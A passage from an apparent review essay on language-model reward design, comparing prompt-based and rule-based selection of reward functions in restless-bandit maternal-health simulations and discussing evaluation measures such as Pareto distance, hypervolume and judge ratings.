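Kim and colleagues suggest showing a small portfolio of policies instead. For every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy must reach a set fraction, such as 90%, of the best possible p-mean. Their algorithm starts by finding the best policy for a very low p. It then searches for a higher p up to which that policy still meets the target, finds the best policy there, and repeats until p reaches 1. With two objectives and a target of 90%, it can start at p = −6.6, because below that the p-mean is never more than about 11% above the lowest score. In a health example with a target of 60%, three policies were enough. The researchers showed each policy's effects by age and education in a bar chart.

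For the pool of A, B and C, a portfolio could consist of B alone, which reaches at least 96% of the best score for every p. However, these percentages include engagement that mothers would have had anyway. B's average gain over the default policy is 11%, compared with 15% for A, so a user who wanted the highest sum would lose more than a quarter of the available gain by choosing B. A portfolio based on score ratios should therefore have a demanding target.

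### Who chooses the rule

Verma and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the user. This is reasonable for a health worker who knows the community, but choosing between a utilitarian and an egalitarian rule is hard in the abstract. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can lead to a very different policy. Showing the user what each rule would do probably helps. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does part of this. Health workers type in a preference, and the tool shows how the resulting reward function changes outcomes for each demographic group in a simulation.

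A user who sees which candidate each rule selects can pick a favourite and then adopt the rule that selects it. That may be harmless when one person is making one decision, but an organisation that has to justify its decisions to the mothers who don't get calls has reason to set the rule, the weights and the clauses before anyone sees the results. The mothers have no say in the rule unless the organisation asks them.

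A defender of prompting could rightly say that a formula isn't more neutral for being written down, since each rule in the table above favours somebody. They could also argue that a language model applies a rule too, because it turns tables into a choice, but this is harder to support. Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a dominated candidate that harmed one of the groups. None of the three rules explains the dominated choices, because a dominated candidate can't have the highest sum or product of positive scores, and it can have the highest minimum only in a tie. The language model may instead have defined the groups differently. If it counted women in their forties as "older" and the researchers counted only women over 50, its choice might have been sensible under its own definition.

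A researcher could try to recover an unstated rule by asking the language model to choose between two invented candidates. One would give low-income mothers a 20% gain and older mothers none. The other would give low-income mothers a 10% gain and older mothers a gain that the researcher varies. The gain at which the model switches candidates would show how it trades one group against the other. If that gain changed when the researcher reordered the candidates or reworded the request, the model wouldn't be applying a stable rule.

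## How the two approaches are measured

To test whether a stated rule chooses rewards better than a language model does, researchers must judge the chosen reward by a measure that favours neither. They use several measures, each of which is incomplete.

### Change in engagement for the favoured groups

In their restless-bandit experiments, Verma and colleagues assume that words such as "low" and "older" refer to the most extreme band of each feature, so "older" in ARMMAN's data means women aged 51 to 60. They score each clause by the percentage change in that group's engagement compared with the default policy. The simulation covers 12 weeks and weights each week at 0.9 of the week before, so engagement in the last week counts for less than a third as much as in the first.

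A composite prompt with two clauses produces two scores, and Verma and colleagues report both their sum and their minimum. Two invented outcomes show why both are needed:

| Outcome | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +30% | −6% | 24 | −6 |
| Second | +5% | +5% | 10 | 5 |

The first outcome has more than twice the sum of the second, but the sums alone don't show that older mothers lost out. Comparing only the minimums favors the second outcome and hides that low-income mothers gained 25 percentage points less under it. With two clauses, subtracting the minimum from the sum gives the score of the group that did better, and the same is true of averages. If the average sum is 20 and the average minimum is 2, the group that did better in each case gained 18% on average.

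The published averages cover 180 cases, made up of 12 composite prompts each applied to the same 15 simulated populations of 2,100 mothers. An average can hide large losses in some cases. The standard errors are probably too small if they were calculated as if the 180 cases were independent, because every prompt uses the same populations.

### Wider definitions of "low" and "high"

A health worker might count women in their forties as older too. Verma and colleagues therefore repeat the evaluation with the two and three most extreme bands. (Their tables label both sets of results as the minimum, but the text makes clear that one set gives the sum.)

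The width of the group matters a great deal, as a printed engagement table for one candidate shows. These are the shares of total engagement that come from each definition of "young" and "old":

| Age bands counted | "Young" | "Old" |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14% | 1% |
| Two | 63% | 9% |
| Three | 91% | 37% |

With three bands, "young" covers ages 10 to 40 and "old" covers 31 to 60, so women aged 31 to 40 belong to both. The score for "young" is almost a score for total engagement. The default policy is already designed to maximise total engagement, so a reward that moves calls elsewhere will often score below zero on this definition, even if it helps the youngest women a lot. With one band, the oldest group is so small that a few calls can change its score by several per cent. If one method beats another under all three definitions, its lead doesn't depend on how "old" is defined, but the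 size of that lead can't be compared across definitions.

### Separating selection from evaluation

External selection picks the candidate with the best selection scores, so comparing the approaches on those same scores would give it a built-in advantage. Verma and colleagues use a separate evaluation score because their baselines have no access to the selection scores.

Reusing the selection score for evaluation would also overstate how good the selected candidate is, because its high score may be partly luck. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, but chance in the simulations gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. Running new simulations of that candidate would remove most of this apparent gain. A sound evaluation therefore needs both a different formula and new simulations.

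The Social Choice Language Model study only partly meets the first condition. Its simulator scorer uses a scoring rule that a language model writes for each clause, while the evaluation always uses the most extreme band. However, the prompt's example answer for "older and rich" uses only the oldest age band and the highest income bracket. If the language model follows that example and writes a rule that gives one point per engaged woman aged 51 to 60, the selection score and the evaluation score are the same calculation.

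For side effects, the selection and evaluation formulas are almost identical. The program selects candidates partly by their earth mover's distance from the default policy and by total engagement, and the researchers evaluate them by the same two measures. The Decision-Language Model gets these objectives only as words in its prompt. The comparison therefore partly tests whether the program achieves the small distance it selects for.

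The second condition, that evaluation uses fresh runs, is harder to verify. Verma and colleagues simulate each policy with 10 random seeds and don't mention separate seeds for evaluation. If they use the same runs for selection and evaluation, a candidate that scored well by luck keeps its inflated score. Luck could also inflate the Decision-Language Model's scores, since it uses tables of simulation results too, but probably by less, because it doesn't consistently pick the highest number.

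A stricter test would choose a reward on one simulated population and evaluate it on another, which is possible because the reward functions depend only on features such as age and income. Cardenoso and Caarls took a similar precaution with robots by retraining each final reward with seeds the search hadn't used. Neither precaution would reveal an error in the simulator. In Verma and colleagues' ARMMAN simulations, the effects of calls are synthetic, so both scores depend on the same assumptions about how mothers respond.

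### Distance from the Pareto front

A gain of 5% for each group may be the best available compromise, or the search may have found another candidate that gives both groups 10%. Readers can't tell which is true from the evaluation scores alone, but they can by comparing the result with the Pareto front.

Suppose four candidates produce these invented percentage gains for two groups: E (10, 2), F (6, 6), G (2, 9) and V (3, 5). F dominates V because it gives both groups larger gains, so a method that chose V could have helped both groups more. E, F and G form the front. The straight-line distance from V to F, the nearest point on the front, is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2.

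E, F and G all have a distance of zero, so this measure can't distinguish a balanced choice from a lopsided one. The distance also depends on which candidates the search found. Verma and colleagues show it only in scatter plots of individual cases and don't give an average for each method.

When the true front is unknown, researchers can pool the results of every method and use the best of them as a substitute, as *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) does for circuit designs. A method can then look closer to the true front than it is if every method in the comparison missed the same good solution.

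### Hypervolume

Hypervolume measures a whole set of candidates. With two objectives, it is the area between the front and a reference point, usually a poor result on both objectives. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) credits the measure to Zitzler and Thiele and says it is popular because it reflects both how good the solutions are and how widely they spread.

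Take the four candidates above and use the default policy, (0, 0), as the reference point. Each candidate covers a rectangle from the reference point to its own scores. The area that the rectangles cover together splits into three strips:

- From 0 to 2 on the first objective, G gives the greatest height: 2 × 9 = 18.
- From 2 to 6, F does: 4 × 6 = 24.
- From 6 to 10, only E remains: 4 × 2 = 8.

The hypervolume is 50. Adding V does not change it, because V's rectangle lies inside F's. Removing F would leave E and G with a hypervolume of 34, so F contributes 16.

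The reference point can decide a comparison. With the point at (0, 0), F has an area of 36 and beats E and G together, which have 34. With the point at (−1, −1), the pair beats F by 54 to 49. *APEX* (2026) warns that the choice of reference point affects how to interpret the result. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the point lies slightly below the worst result of any method on each objective, so adding one very bad method can change the scores of all the others. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) avoids this by setting the scale from a reference front alone.

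Hypervolume is suited to comparing searches, but it can't show whether a language model or a rule chose better from a given pool, because the pool's hypervolume is the same whichever candidate they pick.

### Rounds until the requirements are met

Xie and colleagues measure ERFSL by the number of rounds, which is easy to understand but depends on how strict the user's requirements are. A round also involves more training in some methods than in others, so the number of training runs is a fairer unit. Searches that never succeed have no final count, and leaving them out makes a method look faster than it is. Reporting the share of searches that succeed within a fixed number of training runs would avoid this.

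A language model reads the training log and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether each reward component meets its requirement. The number of corrections a component needs therefore depends partly on whether that answer is right.

### Benchmark scores

BIRD, the benchmark that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces, grades trained policies on 21 simulated robot tasks from four collections. The grade means something different in each:

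- **Meta-World** (robot-arm tasks): the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal at any moment. An arm that pushes an object onto its target and then knocks it off still succeeds.
- **MuJoCo** (simple simulated bodies): a physical quantity such as distance travelled, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best method's average scores 1. Adding a better method would lower everyone else's score.
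- **Assistax** (robots that help with personal care): the share of time in which the tool is in the right place and meets a condition on contact force.
- **HumanoidBench**: walking or crawling speed relative to a target of 1 metre per second. For crawling, the score also depends on how much time the robot spends in the tunnel.

Benchmark scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they can omit objectives that matter to the user. For example, a walking score based on speed does not penalize a violent gait.

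Selection and evaluation are not always separate. On the ten Meta-World tasks, Eureka and most of the other methods select rewards using the same success signal that later determines their benchmark score. RDA has a harder task there because it selects rewards using a vision-language model's ratings, without access to that signal.

### Ratings of behaviour

Ratings can cover qualities that are hard to express in code. Lee and colleagues measure how well a policy follows its instruction by recording five videos and asking GPT-4.1 to rate each one four times, from 1 for complete misalignment to 5 for perfect alignment. They average the ratings and rescale them to a range of 0 to 1. They report the task's success rate separately, which helps to identify a robot that delivers a package by throwing it.

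Rating each video four times reduces random variation, but not an error that GPT-4.1 makes every time. The measure is also close to the one RDA uses for selection. GPT-5 scores each subtask from video during the search, and GPT-4.1 then rates videos of the final policy against the same instruction. The models and scales differ, but if neither model can detect how hard a robot is pressing, a reward that causes excessive force could score well at both stages.

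Human ratings provide a partial check. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced each policy. They judged whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. On clips that both rated, their rankings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. They also know the tasks well, so they may judge differently from the people who would use the robots.

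The correlation between human completion ratings and benchmark scores was 0.78 on Meta-World, 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The two low figures seem to have different causes. On Assistax, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, they gave lower ratings because they didn't regard the robot's movements as walking or crawling. So the benchmark was probably the better guide in the first case and the human ratings in the second. (For this study, the HumanoidBench score was the reward that comes with the benchmark, instead of the speed measure in the main comparison.)

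The study also tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The uncertainty is large, but if this pattern holds, a search that relies on such a judge will be least reliable at choosing between candidates when several are already good.

### What a fair comparison needs

Even a good measure can't show why one approach did better if the two had different resources. To isolate the effect of the selection step, both approaches should use the same language model and select from the same candidates. If each runs its own search, both should at least generate the same number of candidates and have the same policy-training budget. The person or system selecting the candidates should have the same information in both cases. The test should also include enough different prompts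 to rule out one poorly worded prompt as the cause of a bad result.

None of the four main studies meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | Social Choice Language Model | ERFSL | RDA | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language model | Yes, Gemini Pro | Apparently, GPT-4o | Yes, GPT-5 | Yes, Claude Opus 5 writes every reward |
| Same candidates or same number | Partly: 20 each, but the final choices cover different numbers; the single query gets one | Yes, five per round for the main baseline | Apparently, since the compute budget is the same | Yes, 40 each, except CARD with 4 |
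| Same policy-training budget | No policy training, but the simulator scorer needs extra searches and simulations | Unclear: no count for the main baseline | Yes, but RDA can continue from an earlier policy | Mostly: CARD trains less, and RDA continues from earlier policies |
| Same information for the chooser | No | Yes for the main baseline, which gets the same log summaries | No: only RDA uses video | No: methods rank candidates by different signals |
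| Enough prompt variants | No | No | No | Partly: it varies many prompt features, but doesn't test wordings of a trade-off |

Some of these differences are part of what a study is designed to test. Lee and colleagues test whether video helps, so RDA has to receive information that Eureka doesn't. Their result therefore can't show whether RDA would still win if both methods had the video.

Equal budgets can also make a method that needs a large population do worse than it would in its original form. To give each search 40 training runs, BIRD cut Eureka from 16 candidates per round to eight, and REvolve from seven rounds of 16 to five rounds of eight.

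In the Social Choice Language Model study, the number of candidates at the final choice matters most. The study's rule chooses from all 20, while the Decision-Language Model, as Verma and colleagues describe it, returns its pick from the last round of four. If candidates varied in quality at random, the best of 20 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.0 for the best of four. The real gap may be smaller, because later rounds build on earlier winners. Applying the rule to only the last four candidates, or showing the language model all 20 tables, would separate the benefit of the rule from the benefit of having more candidates.

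The simulator scorer's yardsticks require 120 candidates in addition to the 240 for the composite prompts. This extra work may be worthwhile, but a prompt-based method could have generated more candidates with the same effort.

Verma and colleagues tried six versions of external selection (three rules, each with two scorers) but only one reworded reflection prompt for requests to favour two groups. The best of six versions will tend to look better than a single attempt, even if the two approaches are equally good. A fairer test would develop several versions of each approach on one set of requests, then compare the best of each on new requests.

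## Prompting against external selection in restless-bandit experiments

Verma and colleagues compared nine ways of turning a composite prompt into one reward function. The simplest is a single query. The Decision-Language Model and DLM-PromptEngg are prompt-based searches, and the latter adds guidance on reading the results. The other six are versions of the Social Choice Language Model, each combining either the simulator scorer or the language-model scorer with one of three rules. Gemini Pro wrote the reward functions for all nine.

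### The simulated populations

Each population has 2,100 agents, and the planner can help 210 of them in each of 12 weekly rounds. Every method except the single query uses a search that generates 20 candidate rewards.

The agents have three features, and each preference clause favours low or high values of one feature. Each of the 12 composite prompts joins clauses about two different features, such as low income and high education, so some agents can belong to both favoured groups. No prompt combines preferences for opposite ends of one feature, such as the youngest and the oldest mothers, which would conflict more.

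The researchers ran every prompt on 15 synthetic populations and 15 populations based on ARMMAN's data. In the second set, the mothers' features and their chances of engaging without a call come from the data. The effects of calls are synthetic in both sets, because ARMMAN has made too few calls to estimate them well. The simulation uses

chance with a call = chance without a call + δ

where δ varies randomly around the weighted sum w_A·A + w_B·B + w_C·C, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the synthetic populations, A, B and C are feature values between 0 and 1. In the ARMMAN populations, age, income and education take their place. There are three sets of weights, with five populations for each:

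| Dataset | Weight of A (age) | Weight of B (income) | Weight of C (education) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 10 |

These weights produce some strange populations. In the first synthetic dataset, a call makes most agents in the highest band of B less likely to engage. In the other two, the average δ is above 1 for about seven agents in eight. A probability can't exceed 1, so the program presumably caps it there, and a call then guarantees that these agents engage the following week, which no real phone call could do. All the methods are tested on the same populations, so the comparison between them can still be informative, but the size of the gains is a poor guide to what ARMMAN would achieve in practice.

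### Results for two favoured groups

The table shows the average sum and minimum of the two favoured groups' percentage changes in engagement, plus or minus the standard error.

| Method | ARMMAN, sum | ARMMAN, minimum | Synthetic, sum | Synthetic, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | −0.9 ± 1.4 | −7.3 ± 0.7 | −0.3 ± 1.5 | −15.2 ± 0.8 |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2 ± 1.6 | −5.3 ± 0.8 | 3.9 ± 1.4 | −7.8 ± 0.7 |
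| DLM-PromptEngg | 4.3 ± 1.7 | −5.0 ± 0.9 | 7.6 ± 1.5 | −9.3 ± 0.8 |
| Simulator scorer, utilitarian | 21.5 ± 1.8 | 2.2 ± 0.9 | 28.9 ± 2.1 | −2.3 ± 1.0 |
| Simulator scorer, egalitarian | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 16.4 ± 2.0 | −1.2 ± 1.0 |
| Simulator scorer, Nash | 20.6 ± 1.8 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 28.3 ± 2.4 | −4.1 ± 1.2 |
| Language-model scorer, utilitarian | 8.7 ± 1.3 | −6.5 ± 0.6 | 14.3 ± 1.7 | −4.0 ± 0.8 |
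| Language-model scorer, egalitarian | 8.2 ± 1.7 | −1.6 ± 0.8 | 11.4 ± 1.6 | −4.9 ± 0.7 |
| Language-model scorer, Nash | −0.7 ± 1.3 | −9.9 ± 0.7 | 9.5 ± 1.7 | −6.0 ± 0.8 |

The evidence supports the paper's central result that external selection with the simulator scorer beat all three prompt-based methods on both measures and both kinds of data, whichever rule it used. On ARMMAN's data, the Decision-Language Model raised engagement by an average of 11.5% in the group that did better and lowered it by 5.3% in the other. The simulator scorer with the utilitarian rule raised it by an average of 19.3% in the group that did better and 2.2% in the other.

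The closest comparison was between the egalitarian rule and the Decision-Language Model on the ARMMAN sum, where they differed by 5.3 points. That is about 2.3 times the standard error of the difference, assuming the two results are independent. On the synthetic data, every method left the worse-off group below the default policy on average, so even the best method often failed to help both groups.

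### Claims that the tables don't support

Verma and colleagues also report that the language-model scorer does worse than the simulator scorer but better than all three baselines. This is true of the averages on synthetic data, but on ARMMAN's data, this scorer had a lower minimum with the utilitarian rule than either prompt-based search. With the Nash rule, it did worse than both searches on both measures, and its minimum was also lower than the single query's. It had a clear lead only on the minimum with the egalitarian rule.

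They describe the Nash rule as similar to the utilitarian rule but slightly worse. That fits the results with the simulator scorer, but with the language-model scorer the ARMMAN sum fell from 8.7 under the utilitarian rule to −0.7 under the Nash rule. This is odd because the two rules should make nearly the same choices from whole-number ratings between 1 and 5. With two clauses, whenever the highest sum in the pool is at least 7, the candidate with the highest product also has the highest sum. The Nash rule then differs only in preferring more equal ratings among candidates with the same sum, such as 4 and 4 over 5 and 3.

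So the drop of more than nine points probably comes from how ties were resolved or from ratings that changed between runs. Choosing more equal ratings didn't produce more equal outcomes either, since the minimum fell from −6.5 to −9.9. Both results suggest that Gemini Pro's ratings did not predict well who would benefit.

With the simulator scorer, the egalitarian rule lowered the ARMMAN sum by 10 points compared with the utilitarian rule but did not change the minimum, which it is meant to protect. On this measure, choosing the egalitarian rule would have meant giving up a large gain for one group without helping the other.

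This result eases the worry that the study's selection and evaluation scores were the same calculation on the same simulation runs. If they were, the egalitarian rule would have the highest minimum of any rule in every case, because that is what it selects for. The two scores must therefore differ, assuming the rules chose from the same pools.

The extra guidance in DLM-PromptEngg had no clear effect. On synthetic data it raised the sum by 3.7 points and lowered the minimum by 1.5, but neither change is large compared with its standard error. If the changes are real, they are consistent with guidance that covers only single objectives.

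### Wider definitions of the groups

The results above count only the most extreme band of each feature. In ARMMAN's data, the oldest age band and the highest income bracket are both tiny, and seven of the 12 composite prompts favour at least one of them. A few calls to people in these groups could therefore have a large effect on the ARMMAN averages.

The next table gives the results for the two and three most extreme bands. Each cell shows the sum, then the minimum:

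| Method | ARMMAN, two bands | ARMMAN, three bands | Synthetic, two bands | Synthetic, three bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | −5.5 / −7.0 | −10.4 / −7.0 | −0.2 / −13.2 | −3.3 / −12.5 |
| Decision-Language Model | −0.5 / −6.5 | −8.7 / −7.7 | 5.4 / −6.2 | 1.9 / −6.8 |
| DLM-PromptEngg | −3.6 / −7.4 | −9.4 / −7.6 | 8.7 / −7.2 | 4.1 / −7.8 |
| Simulator scorer, utilitarian | 10.6 / −1.2 | −3.4 / −4.4 | 21.9 / −3.6 | 13.7 / −3.6 |
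| Simulator scorer, egalitarian | 7.9 / 0.3 | −0.4 / −2.0 | 11.4 / −2.0 | 8.6 / −1.8 |
| Simulator scorer, Nash | 10.2 / −1.6 | −4.4 / −4.9 | 20.4 / −5.4 | 11.1 / −5.3 |
| Language-model scorer, utilitarian | −0.6 / −6.5 | −8.3 / −6.8 | 10.3 / −4.4 | 6.3 / −4.8 |
| Language-model scorer, egalitarian | −1.9 / −4.7 | −9.5 / −7.1 | 7.8 / −4.4 | 4.1 / −4.7 |
| Language-model scorer, Nash | −4.9 / −8.4 | −10.5 / −8.1 | 6.6 / −5.8 | 3.0 / −6.1 |

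(Standard errors are at most 1.1 for the ARMMAN sums and 0.6 for the ARMMAN minimums. On synthetic data they reach 1.7 and 0.9.)

The simulator scorer stays ahead of every prompt-based method under both wider definitions, so its advantage doesn't depend on the tiny groups. Some of its leads are within the margin of error, though, such as the Nash rule's minimum on synthetic data with two bands. The language-model scorer and the Decision-Language Model perform almost equally on ARMMAN's data.

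The egalitarian rule looks much better here. It has the highest minimum in all four columns, and with three bands on ARMMAN's data it also has the highest sum. This may be because Gemini Pro's yardsticks covered several bands as "low" or "high". The rule would then have protected these wider groups, but not necessarily the most extreme band within them. A health worker who used the rule would need to know which women each yardstick covers.

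With three bands on ARMMAN's data, the single query's minimum is slightly higher than those of both prompt-based searches. The single query is therefore also not always the worst method, contrary to what Verma and colleagues say.

### Adding a clause about side effects

Verma and colleagues then tested requests with an extra objective. These tests used the 12 composite prompts and six prompts with a single clause. External selection used the simulator scorer and the utilitarian rule, with an extra selection score for each new objective. The Decision-Language Model got the new objective as an instruction in its prompt. The results on ARMMAN's data were:

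| Method and extra objective | Change for favoured groups | Unintended shift | Change in total engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model, none | 6.8% | 0.302 | −6.2% |
| Decision-Language Model, avoid unintended shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 | not reported |
| Decision-Language Model, maximise total engagement | 3.4% | not reported | −5.7% |
| External selection, none | 13.1% | 0.316 | −5.4% |
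| External selection, avoid unintended shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 | not reported |
| External selection, maximise total engagement | 8.9% | not reported | −3.9% |
| External selection, both | 11.5% | not reported | −3.9% |

When the program did not score unintended shift, external selection caused as much of it as the Decision-Language Model did, because a stated selection rule protects only the objectives that the program scores. Once the program scored the shift, external selection reduced it by more than two-thirds on ARMMAN's data and from 1.218 to 0.239 on synthetic data.

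The instruction to avoid unintended shifts reduced the Decision-Language Model's shift by only 0.026, which is within the margin of error, and eliminated the gain for the favoured groups. The size of that loss is uncertain. The figure with the instruction is −0.254% in both the preprint's main table and the published version. For the other methods in this test, the preprint's table gives quite different figures from the published version, including a gain of 2.0% for the Decision-Language Model without the instruction. If the researchers recalculated those figures but not the −0.254%, the results with and without the instruction may not be comparable.

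On synthetic data, the instruction to maximise total engagement reduced the Decision-Language Model's loss of engagement from 5.4% to 3.8%, a difference about four times its standard error. On ARMMAN's data, the loss fell by half a percentage point, a less certain difference, and the gain for the favoured groups halved. Verma and colleagues conclude that the added objective didn't improve performance, but a fairer reading is that Gemini Pro partly followed the instruction and did worse on the other objective as a result.

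External selection also traded benefit to the favoured groups for total engagement on ARMMAN's data, but it lost less benefit for each point of engagement recovered. It lost 4.3 points of benefit and recovered 1.5 points of engagement, while the Decision-Language Model lost 3.4 points and recovered 0.5. One reason may be that external selection used a program for the arithmetic, while Gemini Pro had to do the arithmetic itself.

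In two cases, adding an objective seemed to improve external selection's results on the original one. The gain for the favoured groups rose from 13.1% to 15.4% with the shift clause on ARMMAN's data, and from 9.3% to 13.2% with the total-engagement clause on synthetic data. If the selection scores were accurate and the pool stayed the same, an extra objective could not raise this gain. Both increases are at most about twice their standard errors, so they may be due to chance. If they are not, the original scores were inaccurate enough for the extra ones to correct some bad choices.

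Verma and colleagues say the version with both extra objectives also had a low unintended shift, but the table for that test has no column for unintended shift.

### How much depends on the conflict between groups

The six single-clause prompts are a rough test of whether external selection helps mainly when objectives conflict. The published table labels the change for favoured groups a sum, but the text describes an average over the groups, and the figures make sense only as an average. If they were sums, the synthetic results would imply that external selection cut engagement by about 30% in the one group it was meant to help.

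If these tests share their runs with the main comparison, we can estimate the single-clause results by subtracting the composite ones. On ARMMAN's data, this puts external selection about 4 points ahead of the Decision-Language Model for single clauses, compared with about 8 points per group for composite prompts. On synthetic data, the leads are about 3 points for single clauses and about 13 for composite prompts.

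We would expect a small lead on single clauses, because the Decision-Language Model also chose the reward used to score each clause. A policy planned on that scoring reward will score close to the maximum, so external selection tends to pick a reward with much the same effect. The two approaches can differ much more when a second clause competes for the same calls.

### What produced the improvement

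The simulator versions of the Social Choice Language Model differ from the Decision-Language Model in three ways. They use a stated rule, have a calculated score for each clause, and seem to choose from more candidates.

The Decision-Language Model probably chose its final reward function from the last round's four candidates, which fits Behari and colleagues' pseudocode and Verma and colleagues' main text. But Verma and colleagues write in their appendix that the language model receives "all the generated reward functions", which could mean all 20.

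The language-model scorer helps to separate the causes, because it uses the same rules as the simulator scorer but relies on Gemini Pro to judge the tables. The next table splits the total improvement over the Decision-Language Model into two steps, in percentage points:

| Change | ARMMAN, sum | ARMMAN, minimum | Synthetic, sum | Synthetic, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Decision-Language Model to the language-model scorer, utilitarian | +2.5 | −1.2 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
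| From the language-model scorer to the simulator scorer, utilitarian | +12.8 | +8.7 | +14.6 | +1.7 |
| From the Decision-Language Model to the language-model scorer, egalitarian | +2.0 | +3.8 | +7.5 | +3.0 |
| From the language-model scorer to the simulator scorer, egalitarian | +3.2 | +3.7 | +5.0 | +3.7 |

The first step introduces a stated rule, has Gemini Pro judge one clause at a time, and probably raises the number of candidates from four to 20. The second step changes only the scores. With the utilitarian rule on ARMMAN's data, the first step made no clear difference, and the second accounted for most of the improvement. With the egalitarian rule, or on synthetic data, the two steps contributed more equally.

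Better scores were therefore a large part of the advantage, and on ARMMAN's data probably the largest. The Decision-Language Model and the language-model scorer also use tables of simulated engagement, so access to simulation doesn't explain the advantage. The simulator scorer calculates how much each candidate improves on the default policy for each clause, whereas Gemini Pro had to estimate this from the tables.

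Pool size could also matter a lot. The standard error for the single query implies that its ARMMAN sums had a standard deviation of about 18 points across the 180 cases. Some of that variation comes from differences between prompts and populations, so the spread within one pool is probably smaller. If the standard deviation within a pool were 10 points, the best of 20 random candidates would beat the best of four by about 8 points on average, which is half of the utilitarian rule's lead over the Decision-Language Model. But a larger pool helps only if the scores can identify its best candidates. Selection with the language-model scorer used all 20 candidates and gained little on ARMMAN's data.

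The number of candidates also affects how we should judge the Decision-Language Model's dominated choices. If Gemini Pro saw only the last four candidates, the better one may not have been among them. In that case, the dominated choice would result from the search failing to keep a good early candidate, not from Gemini Pro misjudging the trade-off. The paper reports that dominated choices occurred in many cases but gives no count.

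The selection rule's effect is easier to see by comparing the simulator versions, which use the same candidate pool and scores. Replacing the sum with the minimum changed the ARMMAN sum from 21.5 to 11.5, so users can control the outcome through the choice of rule. In one plotted case, for agents with low B and low C, the selected candidate mostly helped the low-C group under the utilitarian rule and helped the two groups more evenly under the egalitarian rule. The experiments don't show whether Gemini Pro could have applied either rule if the prompt had stated it and supplied the scores.

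### Later experiments with newer models

The published version of the study still uses Gemini Pro. A search of preprints found no rerun of the comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, although one may have appeared elsewhere.

*VORTEX* reports the closest later experiment, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and compares a method of revising prompts with the Decision-Language Model. The planner can call up to 400 of 800 simulated mothers each round, so calls are much less scarce than in Verma and colleagues' study. With no stated preference, 22% of calls went to low-income mothers. A request to favour them raised this to 75% but somewhat reduced total engagement. Over five rounds, *VORTEX*'s method steadily increased coverage of the favoured group. The Decision-Language Model's results varied widely between rounds, and its total engagement fell sharply at one point.

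So the Decision-Language Model remained unstable with a newer language model, at least in this setting. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The printed prompt for the new method sets a target of 50% coverage and suggests keeping each extra reward between −0.02 and 0.02. Whatever the feedback contains, adding so little to the original reward is less likely to cause a large loss of total engagement than replacing that reward completely, as the Decision-Language Model does.

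The feedback can also be noisy. In one printed log, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed exactly the same rewards in the first two rounds, yet the share of calls to older mothers rose from 53.3% to 54.0% and total engagement fell slightly. The program treated these differences as the result of a revision. It also recommended a higher reward to reach 50% coverage after reporting that the policy had already exceeded that level.

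The main experiments favour one group at a time, so the conflict is between that group and total engagement. They don't include the Social Choice Language Model. A comparison table in the paper lists that model as unable to handle multiple objectives, but it handles them in Verma and colleagues' test with a total-engagement clause.

*VORTEX* and *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) both criticise reward functions written from a user's preferences because such functions can undermine the system's original goal. Verma and colleagues' results give this criticism some support. In their total-engagement test, every method did worse than the default policy, although the extra clause reduced external selection's loss on synthetic data to 0.6%.

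Another approach is to train the language model to make better choices. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) both use reward design for restless bandits as a test task. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, here candidate reward functions, with one in each pair marked as better. The first paper notes that these pairs are hard to judge because the quality of a reward depends on the policy it produces. For a composite prompt, whoever labels the pairs must also decide how to balance the groups, so the training data determines the trade-off.

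### Is prompt engineering "not sufficient"?

Verma and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering is "not sufficient to adequately deal with the multi-objective nature of composite prompts", and that an external component is needed. Their results support only the narrower claim that Gemini Pro, choosing from tables with the prompts they tried, did worse than a program that scored each clause and applied a rule.

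The general claim rests mainly on DLM-PromptEngg, which isn't enough to support it because its guidance doesn't address conflicts between groups. The failed instruction to avoid unintended shifts is better evidence because it named a second objective, but it was vague and required Gemini Pro to compare whole distributions without calculating the differences. The instruction to maximise total engagement had some effect, so wording can change the choice even with this older model.

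The language-model scorer with the utilitarian rule is an external component, but on ARMMAN's data it protected the worse-off group no better than the prompt-based searches did. The results therefore don't show that an external component is enough, either.

A direct test would give a current language model the simulator's scores for all 20 candidates, with and without a stated rule, and compare its choices with the program's. Using the original pools, each version would need only 180 queries for each kind of data. If the language model chose well with the scores but badly with the tables, the original weakness was in reading the results. If it still favoured one group unpredictably when the prompt stated no rule, the case for making the choice outside the language model would be much stronger.

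## What search and scoring add in robot-control experiments

Researchers have tested automated reward design on many more robot tasks than restless-bandit tasks. On most of the robot tasks, they judge a trained policy by a single score, such as its success rate, so nobody has to decide how much of one objective to give up for another. The experiments are therefore better evidence about search and scoring than about explicit trade-offs. They also show what can happen to an objective that the user cares about but the score leaves out.

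### How RDA scores a policy from video

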